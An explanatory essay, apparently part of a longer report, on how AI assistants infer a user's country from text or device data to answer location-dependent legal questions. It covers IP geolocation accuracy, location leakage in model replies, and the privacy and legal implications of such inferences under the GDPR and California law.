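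The problem is harder when the location determines whether the assistant will help at all, because a statement is weaker evidence when people gain something by making it falsely. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant explains how to grow cannabis only to people in Canada. Of every 100 people who ask, 40 are in Canada and say so, while 60 are elsewhere. If 5% of those 60 falsely claim to be in Canada, the claim is true 93% of the time (40 out of 43). Once people learn that they need to make this claim to get the instructions, half of the 60 might make it, and it would then be true only 57% of the time (40 out of 70).

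OpenAI applies similar reasoning to political persuasion. When a user describes himself and asks the model to change his vote, the model should give general arguments rather than ones tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda by posing as the target. OpenAI also tells its models never to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. That rule is about intent, but a question about location asked only for that purpose has the same weakness, since a dishonest user can give whichever answer avoids a refusal.

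Some users will misstate their location, so an assistant should offer location-dependent help only if the resulting harm would be tolerable. A user's claim to be in Canada doesn't make instructions safe to give if they would be dangerous when misused. If the instructions would do little harm anywhere, demanding a location mostly inconveniences honest users and wrongly restricts those who prefer not to say where they are.

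## Does location data from the device or account settle the matter?

The company that runs an assistant may already have an estimate of where a user is, apart from anything she types, which would spare her a clarifying question. This estimate can come from several sources, and each indicates something slightly different.

| Source | What it indicates | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) | Where the connection seems to join the internet | She uses a private network, a satellite link or a phone abroad |
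| Device location (GPS or nearby wifi) | Where the phone or computer is | She is asking about somewhere else |
| Account address or billing country | Where she lives or pays | She has moved or is travelling |
| Saved memory | Where she said she was in an earlier chat | The information is out of date |
| Time zone | A wide band of the globe | Many countries share it |

Even when a company has location data from a user's device or account, its language model receives that data only if the company adds it to the model's input, for example with a line in the system prompt such as "The user is in Ontario, Canada".

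### What the main assistants collect

ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from her IP address, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. If someone in San Francisco asks for good restaurants nearby, it may search for "top restaurants San Francisco". If memory is on, it can also take the city from an earlier chat. Sharing the device's location is optional and off by default. The help page describes a setting for device location but none for the IP estimate.

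Gemini always collects some location data, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). By default, it uses the general area from the IP address, or the home or work address in the user's Google account. Precise device location requires permission, which users can withdraw. Even if they do, Gemini may receive a precise location from another Google service, such as Maps.

Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* describes two uses of IP addresses. Claude may use a user's IP address to find their city or region for features such as web search, and Anthropic uses it to infer their country or region to enforce its terms and prevent abuse. Users can switch off only the first use. The help page doesn't specify whether Claude receives the second estimate.

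Meta AI uses a location based on things like device settings and activity across Meta's products, and Meta directs users to its Privacy Center to manage that location. Switching off a phone's location services doesn't prevent every estimate of this kind, and Apple warns that apps and websites may still find other ways to locate the device.

Some services forward questions to another company's model. Duck.ai, which offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, adds the date, the user's time zone and the units of measurement she probably prefers, according to DuckDuckGo. It adds her city to the model's instructions only if she turns that option on. When Siri passes a request to ChatGPT, it also sends the time zone, country and language, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*. Apple hides the IP address but provides a general location based on it, for purposes such as preventing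 fraud.

OpenAI and Anthropic both present location mainly as a way to help with local search results. Neither company explains in its help pages whether ChatGPT or Claude would use it to answer a question like "Can I carry pepper spray?", which doesn't mention a place even though the answer depends on one. A user who has shared her location therefore can't assume that a legal answer takes it into account.

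### How accurate is an IP address?

Companies locate an IP address by looking it up in a database that assigns blocks of addresses to locations. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) checked four of these databases against 37,302 observations from known locations in 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country less than 1% of the time.

The databases were much less precise within countries, especially for phones. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed connections such as home broadband, but 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. Mobile operators often share IP addresses among customers spread over a large area, and about 70% of mobile address blocks covered places more than 100 km apart. With an error of 200 km, the country is usually still right, but a user in Illinois could be placed in Indiana, which has very different laws on abortion and cannabis.

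In *IPGeoAI*, Kadimisetty, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPS data to test a leading commercial IP location database at Meta, where they work. The database gave the right state or region 76.6% of the time and the right city 30.1% of the time, while their own model reached 79.2% and 36.5%. The database therefore got the region wrong in nearly one case in four, although they describe finding a user's country or region as arguably a solved problem. Their data covers cities around the world, so the rate for American states may differ. If it is similar, an IP address is a poor basis for telling an American which state's abortion law applies to her.

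As early as 2011, a study summarised in *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019) concluded that IP geolocation databases could claim to be accurate for countries but not for cities. That study and another from the same year found that the databases placed too many addresses in the United States, the country language models also default to.

Country errors are rare on average, but they affect some users repeatedly. Nabi and colleagues found that the errors clustered in particular blocks of addresses. Some errors confused neighbouring countries, as when a database placed German connections in France. Two databases each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. If an assistant relied on either database, a Fijian using one of those connections who asked about keeping a handgun at home could get an answer based on American law every time.

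A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites receive the server's address instead of the user's. Someone in Lahore who uses one to read a blocked site may appear to be in Amsterdam. An employer's VPN can have the same effect without the user thinking about it. Nabi and colleagues excluded addresses that appeared at more than one site, partly to remove VPNs, so their figure of less than 1% doesn't cover this problem.

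Databases can also be wrong about where a server is. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Leung and Gasser (2026) looked up public servers that network engineers use for testing. Six databases gave the right country 52% to 96% of the time, depending on the database and the type of address. Both researchers work for IPinfo, whose database ranked first, so the ranking needs an independent check. They didn't study VPNs, but VPN servers may be similarly hard to place.

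An IP address can show the wrong country when a user is roaming, because many mobile operators route a customer's data through her home country. A Canadian on holiday in Texas could still have a Canadian IP address, while GPS on the same phone would correctly show Texas.

### When the position is right but the law is wrong

Precise device location avoids most of these errors, but it shows only where the device is. Suppose a woman from Detroit is staying in Windsor, Ontario, and asks, "Can I take the rest of these cannabis gummies home?" Her phone correctly places her in Ontario, where adults may carry limited amounts of cannabis. Michigan also allows adults to have cannabis, but taking it across the border is illegal under both countries' federal law. An assistant that checked only the possession rules in Ontario and Michigan would wrongly tell her that she could take the gummies home.

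Suppose a Pakistani student in Manchester asks whether she could get in trouble for a joke about the Prophet that she posted last week. England abolished its blasphemy offences in 2008, but Pakistan's penal code also applies to what Pakistani citizens do abroad. If she is about to fly home to Lahore, she urgently needs to know Pakistan's law, but even perfectly accurate GPS data would show only that she is in Manchester.

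### Adding a location to every request

A company could add the user's country to every prompt so the model would always have it for legal questions. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, studied how this affects requests unrelated to place. They gave five models 100 open-ended prompts, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", and repeated each prompt for 193 countries. They put the country in a short user profile before the prompt, in the system prompt, or in both.

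They then counted how often the reply named the country, which they call *location leakage*. For example, when the profile listed Kiribati as the location, Qwen3-8B began its metaphor with "Time is a tide in Kiribati".

| Model | User profile | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
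| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

When the prompt gave no location, the rate was 0.04% or less for every model. Col and Chan describe the largest increase, for Llama, as 793-fold, but that multiple is so high because the baseline was only 8 replies out of 19,300. The percentage is more informative. With the country in both places, Llama named it in almost a third of its replies, although nothing in the prompts called for it.

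The exact rates are less certain. The researchers searched for the country's name in the first 500 characters of each reply, so they would have missed replies that mentioned only a city, such as Sydney or Bishkek. But they also instructed the models to "avoid being generic" in the system prompt, which may have encouraged local detail. GPT-5-nano's figure for both methods comes from 5,363 replies instead of 19,300. For Llama with a user profile, the published count of 1,714 leaks would be 8.9% of 19,300 replies, not the reported 22.3%, so either the count is wrong or the sample was smaller.

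When the location field was filled with "Unknown", Llama used that word in up to 2.9% of its replies, in phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown". A company that has no location for a user should therefore leave the field out.

Leakage may also be hard to train away. Col and Chan further trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to give the same neutral reply whatever the country, but neither model's leakage changed significantly. Both models are small, and the researchers tried only a lightweight form of training.

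A stray mention of Kiribati in a metaphor does little harm, and the study included no legal questions. Supplying a location probably helps with legal questions, as it helped most of Miao and colleagues' models choose units. But the line giving the location also affects requests where the country is irrelevant.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests depend on where the user is (an invented figure). If Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the other 980 as it did the test prompts, it would mention the country needlessly in about 37 of them with the system prompt and 157 with the user profile. It would probably do so less often when asked to fix code. A needless mention is much less harmful than giving the user the wrong country's law, so these numbers don't rule out sending the location every time.

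An assistant could get most of the benefit with less leakage by looking up the location only when the answer depends on it. That works only if it recognises that the answer to a question like "Can I carry pepper spray?" depends on location. A company could also send the location with an instruction to ignore it when irrelevant, but Col and Chan didn't test whether models would comply.

### When the device and the text disagree

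Device location is most useful when the text fits two places. In the earlier cannabis example, a user who lived in "Hamilton" was twice as likely to be in Canada as in New Zealand. Suppose that 90% of people who need New Zealand law connect from New Zealand, compared with 1% of those who need Canadian law. These numbers are invented, but they allow for travellers and VPNs. A New Zealand IP address then has a likelihood ratio of 90, which changes the odds from 2 to 1 for Canada to 45 to 1 for New Zealand. With the loss values used earlier for carrying cannabis, the assistant should now answer "no" without asking.

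Device location should usually outweigh spelling and language. If a user writes "neighbour" but her phone is in Ohio, Ohio is the better guess.

Location data should count for less when the text connects the question to another place. Suppose a woman whose phone is in Barcelona writes, "My GP in Leeds is referring me for an abortion. How long do I have?" Spain allows abortion on request up to 14 weeks, while England's limit for most abortions is 24. The referral shows that she needs English law, and she may just be on holiday in Spain. If she had mentioned only that she came from Leeds, she might need either country's law, so the assistant should give both limits or ask where she plans to have the abortion.

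When an assistant relies on device data, it should tell the user which place it inferred and how, as in "Your connection appears to be in Spain, where the limit is 14 weeks." A user with a VPN could then spot a wrong location. Google's search results pages similarly end with a note on how Google estimated the user's location. OpenAI advises people who get local results for the wrong area to include their city in the question, but this helps only those who notice the error.

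Col and Chan's experiment can't show how models handle such conflicts, because its prompts named no competing place. The test by Mor-Lan and colleagues comes closer. In that test, even a line such as "Locale: Mexico" didn't always prevent an American answer.

A direct test would indicate one country in the system prompt and a different one in the user's message, then record which country's law the model applied. It would need some cases where the message is the better guide and others where the device data is. A model that always followed the message would get the Leeds question right, but it would give Texas law to the Dublin user who pasted in an American news story.

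## Does inferring location from text intrude on privacy?

Guessing a user's location can give her the right country's law, but it also means deducing a personal fact that she didn't state. The argument that this intrudes on her privacy has four premises:

1. The user did not state her location.
2. She did not expect the assistant to deduce it.
3. The deduction can harm her.
4. Deducing a fact about someone intrudes on her privacy when the first three premises are true.

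The first three are matters of fact, and they are true of some users and false of others. The fourth is a moral claim.

### What the user left out

The first premise is often false of a whole chat history, even when it is true of the latest question. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, a model flagged 34.5% of messages as containing personal information, and about 4% of all messages revealed something about location or mobility. If an assistant has access to earlier chats, the user may therefore already have told it where they live.

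Leaving out a location without thinking is also different from withholding it on purpose. Most people who ask "Can I carry pepper spray?" omit the country because they wouldn't need to mention it to a neighbour. Someone who types "in Lahore" and deletes it before sending has chosen not to share it, and an assistant that guesses the location overrides that choice. Both users may send the same message, so the assistant can't tell them apart.

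### Do people expect the deduction?

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) surveyed 240 US adults for *Beyond PII*. ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) Each participant read four short comments from SynthPAI, the collection of comments by invented people. Each comment allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income or location, and participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight.

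Participants spotted the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from random answers. Only 8% spotted it in all four comments, and 14% missed it every time. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%), so the overall result understates how well people anticipate guesses about their location.

Even 67% may be too high an estimate for everyday use, because the participants knew they were looking for clues and had just done a practice example. When a comment revealed where its writer was born, they most often chose current location as the revealed attribute. A model makes the same mistake when it places an emigrant in her old country.

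People are much less comfortable with an intrusive inference when it also surprises them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences about 18 American ChatGPT users from their chat histories, and the users rated 215 of these inferences. On a five-point scale, average comfort was 4.82 for inferences that users found neither intrusive nor surprising, 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected, and 1.74 for those that were both intrusive and surprising. The last two groups contained only 12 and 23 inferences, and the study did not report on location separately.

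The second premise is therefore weak for a user who mentions her GP and a £200 fine, since she would probably be more surprised by an answer about Ohio than by one about the UK. It is stronger for someone whose only clue to her location was a phrase she didn't know was regional.

### How a guess can harm

Zaman and Garimella distinguish between the harm of exposing a user by guessing correctly and the harm of misattribution when the guess is wrong. For legal questions, misattribution means that the assistant applies the wrong country's law. Exposure is harder to find within a single conversation, because most users would want the assistant to guess correctly if it uses the guess only to answer their question.

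With one exception, a correct guess about a user's location does harm only when somebody keeps it, shares it or uses it for another purpose. The exception would arise if a company told its assistant to withhold information about abortion from anyone who seems to be in a place that bans it. A correct guess would then harm the user immediately, even if nobody else learned of it.

Refusing to guess has victims too, because the model then falls back on its default.

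### Understanding any message requires inference

The main objection to the fourth premise is that nobody can understand language without inferring things the speaker left unstated. If a user asks whether she can take a penknife on the tube, the assistant has to work out that she means the London Underground. Someone who asks a question whose answer depends on a place is in effect asking the listener to work out the place.

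This objection is convincing for any inference needed to answer the question, but it doesn't justify others, including inferring a more precise location than the answer needs. Answering the penknife question doesn't require guessing the user's religion or immigration status, although the same messages might support a guess.

The fourth premise is therefore too broad. A better version is that a deduction intrudes when it goes further than the request requires or when someone uses it for a purpose the request doesn't cover.

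### How coarse is a country?

A second reply is that a country reveals very little, because millions of people share it. The standard way to measure this is in *bits*, where each bit halves the number of people a description could fit:

bits = log₂(N / n)

Here N is the number of people in the world, about 8.2 billion, and n is the number who fit the description. Singling out one person takes about 33 bits. Knowing that someone is in the United Kingdom, which has about 69 million people, provides 7 of those bits.

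The reply is weaker for people who are unusual where they live. Finland had 46,696 Ukrainian speakers at the end of 2025, so a message in Ukrainian from someone in Finland supplies more than 17 bits of identifying information, over half of what it takes to identify the sender. The sender's sex and full date of birth would supply roughly another 15. A correct guess would therefore often expose most the people whom assistants are most likely to place in the wrong country.

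A user's country can also be sensitive even when it doesn't help identify her. A company that has her name and email address already knows who she is, but a guess at her country also indicates whose law and police she is subject to.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of *contextual integrity*, which she set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010). On this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it, not that it stays secret. For example, a patient who tells her doctor about a pregnancy expects the doctor to tell a midwife, but not her employer.

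To judge a flow of information, the theory considers who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. For a guessed location, the person and the kind of information can stay the same while the other features change:

| | Used once | Stored in a profile | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The model writing the reply | The company, and the model in later chats | An advertiser, another company or the police |
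| Purpose | The question she asked | Questions she hasn't asked yet | The recipient's own aims |
| Terms | The answer depends on it | A setting she may not have seen | A contract or a legal order |

An assistant that guesses a user's location and uses the guess only once follows the norms of asking for help. A librarian asked about tenancy law will assume the caller means the local law, and few callers would object.

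Storing a guess about a user's location is different from using it for one answer. A librarian would be storing such a guess if she wrote "probably Pakistani, asks about blasphemy" on a caller's library card. Storage can spare the user from repeating herself, but the guess may have come from a text she was editing for someone else, and it becomes wrong when she moves. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues objected to lasting conclusions drawn from pasted documents or one-off requests, and wanted conclusions tied to a particular task to expire.

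Passing an inferred location to an advertiser shares it with someone the user never chose to talk to. Monteiro and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they were with different uses of an AI's conclusions. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 with the AI company using a conclusion to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it to target ads, and 2.34 with outside tools acting on it. Each recipient was paired with a different purpose, so the study can't show how much each affected comfort. It also had few participants, and they were unusually familiar with AI.

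Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced ads based on the content of conversations, so this concern is no longer hypothetical. An advertiser may learn a user's location even if the AI company never shares it. Suppose a firm pays to reach people in Texas who ask about abortion, and the AI company shows them the ad without naming anyone. If a woman clicks on the ad, the firm learns that the AI company put her in that group.

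Monteiro and colleagues did not ask about police or courts. Most people accept that investigators with a warrant may read some private messages, so contextual integrity doesn't rule out every flow of information to them. But it also considers whether a flow supports the purpose of the setting, and people ask legal questions to learn the rules before they act. If asking "Is this a crime?" can produce evidence against them, the people with most reason to ask may stop asking. Chats with an assistant generally lack the legal protection that lets clients speak freely to a lawyer.

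The theory is hard to apply to new technology because it depends on established norms about information flows, and people have had only a few years to form any for AI assistants. For instance, the comparison with a librarian may not hold because a librarian forgets most callers. Researchers can use surveys to see which norms are forming, but people may grow used to practices they would have rejected at first.

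### Location beside a sensitive question

A user's question and location can together suggest a crime that neither would suggest alone. A question about abortion reveals something private, but in most countries it doesn't point to an offence. It can if the user appears to be in El Salvador, which bans abortion entirely and has imprisoned women for it. Similarly, a joke about the Prophet Muhammad is no crime in Manchester but could lead to a death sentence in Lahore.

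Combining people's questions with their inferred locations can help an investigator narrow a search. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people in a set of chat logs ask how to end a pregnancy, and 10 of them live in a country where that is a crime. An investigator who has only the questions can pick out those 10 no better than by chance. Now suppose that a model guesses everyone's country. It correctly places 8 of the 10, and wrongly places about 10 of the other 990 in the same country. The investigator now has a list of about 18 people, and the share who live where abortion is a crime has risen from 1% to about 44%.

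Guessing users' locations has made the logs far more dangerous to the 8 people on the list who live where abortion is illegal. It has also cast suspicion on the 10 who live where it is lawful.

In 2022, Meta gave Nebraska police a mother and daughter's Facebook messages under a warrant, and prosecutors used them in a case about an illegal abortion. Pakistani courts have sentenced people to death for blasphemy in WhatsApp messages. Neither example involved a guessed location, because the authorities already knew whom they were investigating. A guessed location matters more when someone searches the messages of many strangers.

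The questions where a user most needs the right country's law are often the ones where a record of her country could hurt her most. An assistant that ignored her location would protect her from that exposure but could lead her to break a law she was trying to follow.

### Asking instead of inferring

When an assistant asks "Which country is this about?", the user can name only the country, give a false answer or decline to answer. She also learns that the assistant's response depends on the place. She gets neither the choice nor this information when the assistant silently guesses.

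But her answer puts "Pakistan" in the transcript in her own words, next to a question about blasphemy. Inferring her location usually leaves a record too, because a reply that cites Pakistan's penal code shows which country the assistant assumed. That record is less explicit, though, and she could at least say that the assumption was the assistant's.

How much a user reveals by stating her country depends on what is already in the chat. It adds little if she has mentioned rupees, a Lahore bus route and a Pakistani exam, but it provides nearly all the information about her location if she has written only one sentence in English with no local details. An explicit statement is also easier to find and delete later than cues scattered over months of conversation.

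For questions as dangerous as this one, a short answer covering several countries can avoid both problems. The assistant could give the penalties in Pakistan and India without knowing which country she was in, and the transcript wouldn't record her country.

### Three tests for implicit personalization

Jin and colleagues propose judging each use of an inferred background by questions from three schools of moral philosophy:

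- *Consequentialism*, which judges acts by their results, asks whether the personalized answer does more good than the general one, for whom, and over what period.
- *Deontology*, which judges acts by duties and rules, asks whether using the background breaks a law or regulation, for example on privacy or discrimination.
- *Contractualism*, which looks for principles that people could agree on, asks whether people accept the practice after public discussion, and whether users know about it and have given consent.

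They add that a stored background raises further questions, such as how long it will last and who else can get it.

Whether the inference is acceptable depends on how the model uses it. Jin and colleagues judge that adapting an answer to British or American culture is good for the user, but that giving students worse essays because of their dialect is bad. Guessing a user's country to answer a legal question resembles the first case if the guess is accurate. If the model mistakes a Nigerian programmer for an American, a general answer would be more helpful, so personalization can benefit users on average while serving a particular group worse than a general answer would.

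The second test is narrower than its name suggests because Jin and colleagues leave out duties that no statute mentions. Many deontologists think people have such duties, so a practice could be legal and still violate people's rights. Jin and colleagues also don't explain how to decide when the three tests disagree.

Consent is the hardest test to meet. Accepting a company's terms is weak evidence that a user agreed to any particular deduction. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues knew they had typed the messages, but they didn't regard this as permission to turn every message into a lasting claim about themselves. A user also can't consent for anyone else. When the brother in Sydney asks about pepper spray for his sister, the assistant may infer where she lives, even though she has never used the assistant.

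### Is a guessed location personal data in Europe?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data in Article 4 as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable ...". This definition covers inferences as well as facts that people supply. The same article defines *profiling* to include automated analysis or prediction of a person's location. If a company attaches the guess "lives in Ireland" to a user's account, that guess is therefore almost certainly personal data.

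The EU's Court of Justice has supported this broad reading. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper were the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments count if they relate to a person. But in *YS and others* (2014), it held that the facts about the applicant in a Dutch official's note on a residence application were personal data, while the legal analysis was not. By analogy, "the user is in Finland" is information about the user, but "Finnish law sets a 12-week limit" is not.

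Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned comments by a failed bank's former shareholders and creditors, which an EU agency had passed to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The EU Court of Justice ruled that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, but that coded data are not always personal data for the recipient, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that much depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that that regulation's definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's.

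A company that shares coded chats with researchers may therefore be handling personal data while the researchers are not. Researchers who can infer that a writer is Brazilian can't necessarily identify the writer, because over 200 million people fit that description. The Court also ruled that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so an AI company can't avoid that duty by arguing that a later recipient won't know who they are.

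### When location becomes sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal a person's health, religious beliefs, ethnic origin, political opinions or sex life, among other things. Location is not on the list, so a guess that someone is in Texas gets no extra protection on its own, but it may get some when combined with their question about abortion.

Three rulings suggest how far this extends. In *OT* (2022), the Court held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, and that the protection covers such indirect disclosure. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), which concerned Facebook's tracking of visits to other websites, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even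 though customers might be buying for someone else.

A question about ending a pregnancy could count as health data on similar reasoning, even if the user is asking for a friend. A question about blasphemy is a less clear case, since believers, atheists and journalists might all ask it. The Court has not ruled on either kind of question when put to an AI assistant.

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of someone's characteristics or preferences. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business for their data are generally entitled to see such inferences, including those the business generated itself. An inferred country stored in a user's profile fits the Act's definition better than a guess that the model uses once and discards.

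The Californian law counts *precise geolocation* as sensitive, and defines it as data from a device that locate a person within a radius of 1,850 feet (about 560 metres). A country or state guessed from spelling doesn't meet this definition, because it is far too coarse and doesn't come from a device. But the law also counts health, religious beliefs, and citizenship or immigration status as sensitive, so a profile that combined a guessed country with one of these would still contain sensitive information.

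### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people less control over conclusions drawn about them than over data they supply. People may be able to see an inference but have trouble challenging it, because the Court has tended to leave the accuracy of assessments to other areas of law. Zaman and Garimella cite the paper for the claim that the GDPR offers "virtually no protection" against inferred data. That claim is too strong given *Nowak*, but the protection is less complete than the definition of personal data suggests.

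Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right covering high-risk inferences, which they define as those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are reliable. People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

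A guess used once to answer a legal question would mostly fall outside this right, since the assistant can verify it by asking the user. The right would matter more if a lender used the guess. The lender would have to justify judging applicants by their spelling and explain why it relied on a method that misplaced nearly half of Pakistani users in Zaman and Garimella's test.

### Removing names and rewriting the text

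Masking names leaves many other cues in place. In a later test on 426 Reddit profiles, the Microsoft tool that Staab and colleagues had used before lowered GPT-4's accuracy across eight personal attributes only from 86.7% to 66.3%. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, Rescriber, a tool that flags personal details in prompts, found some in 78% of the comments. Replacing those details with placeholders blocked the inference in 24% of the flagged comments, and replacing them with vaguer wording blocked it in 12%. Rescriber's makers designed it to find explicit details, so this was a harder task than they built it for.

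Participants who rewrote the comments themselves succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with the same simple instructions. One comment described an executed monarch who haunts the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", but a model could still infer Munich. A participant prevented that inference by writing "the local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and leaving out the ornate halls.

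Wang and colleagues also analysed 124 of the participants' rewrites. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy but worked only 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting words, 67% for generalising and 71% for adding ambiguity. The researchers had tried to choose equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites, so these figures are useful for comparing strategies but overstate how often each would succeed in practice.

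Staab and colleagues automated the process with two models. One guesses the writer's attributes and identifies the clues it used, and the other rewrites the text to remove those clues. The two steps then repeat. With GPT-4 in both roles, the accuracy of the guesses across all attributes fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. People who compared the rewritten text with the Microsoft tool's masked text found it much easier to read, and 93% considered it usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% for the masked text.

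The researchers sorted the profiles by the most precise location on record for each. The table shows how often GPT-4 could infer that location.

| Treatment | Country | State | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tool | 59.2% | 14.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4, one round | 61.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4, three rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 1.3% |

Cities and states nearly disappeared, while countries often survived. Leaving the country in is a partial failure for someone posting on a forum, but it is close to ideal for someone asking an assistant about pepper spray in Canada, because the assistant can give the right law without learning her city. An American asking about abortion would lose her state, which the answer depends on, and would have to add "in New Mexico" herself.

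A rewriting tool must also read the original message, so using an online one means sending the private details to another company. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that people can run on their own hardware, came close to GPT-4's results, but it is too large for an ordinary phone or laptop. No test can guarantee anonymity against a better model or someone who already knows the writer.

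### Not storing the guess, or showing it

A company can avoid building a profile by discarding each guess after the reply. This prevents an old guess from affecting later answers, but it offers little protection against outsiders if the company keeps the messages, because anyone who obtains them can infer the location again, perhaps with a better model.

Companies' policies on keeping messages therefore matter more than their policies on guesses about location. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe the rules as of September 2025. Anthropic was extending retention from 30 days to five years for consumers who did not opt out of having their chats used for training. ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" kept conversations for up to 30 days. For part of 2025, a US court order in a New York Times lawsuit required OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted.

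Showing users what a system has inferred about their location does more to help them correct wrong inferences than to protect them from exposure. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that linked each inference to the messages behind it, and participants used these links to decide what to correct and what to restrict. A user in Pakistan who saw "Location: United States, because you write fluent English about software" could correct the entry before she asked about guns. If the entry correctly said Pakistan, she could delete it, but the messages that revealed her location would remain.

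A displayed profile may also differ from the assumptions that shape the answer. Monteiro and colleagues caution that their tool doesn't reveal how commercial systems model their users, and CAPRI showed that a model can name one country and answer for another. A note in the reply, such as "I'm assuming you're in Ireland", is more reliable because it concerns the answer the user is about to act on. But if the user shares her phone with a controlling partner, even that note could reveal more than she wants.
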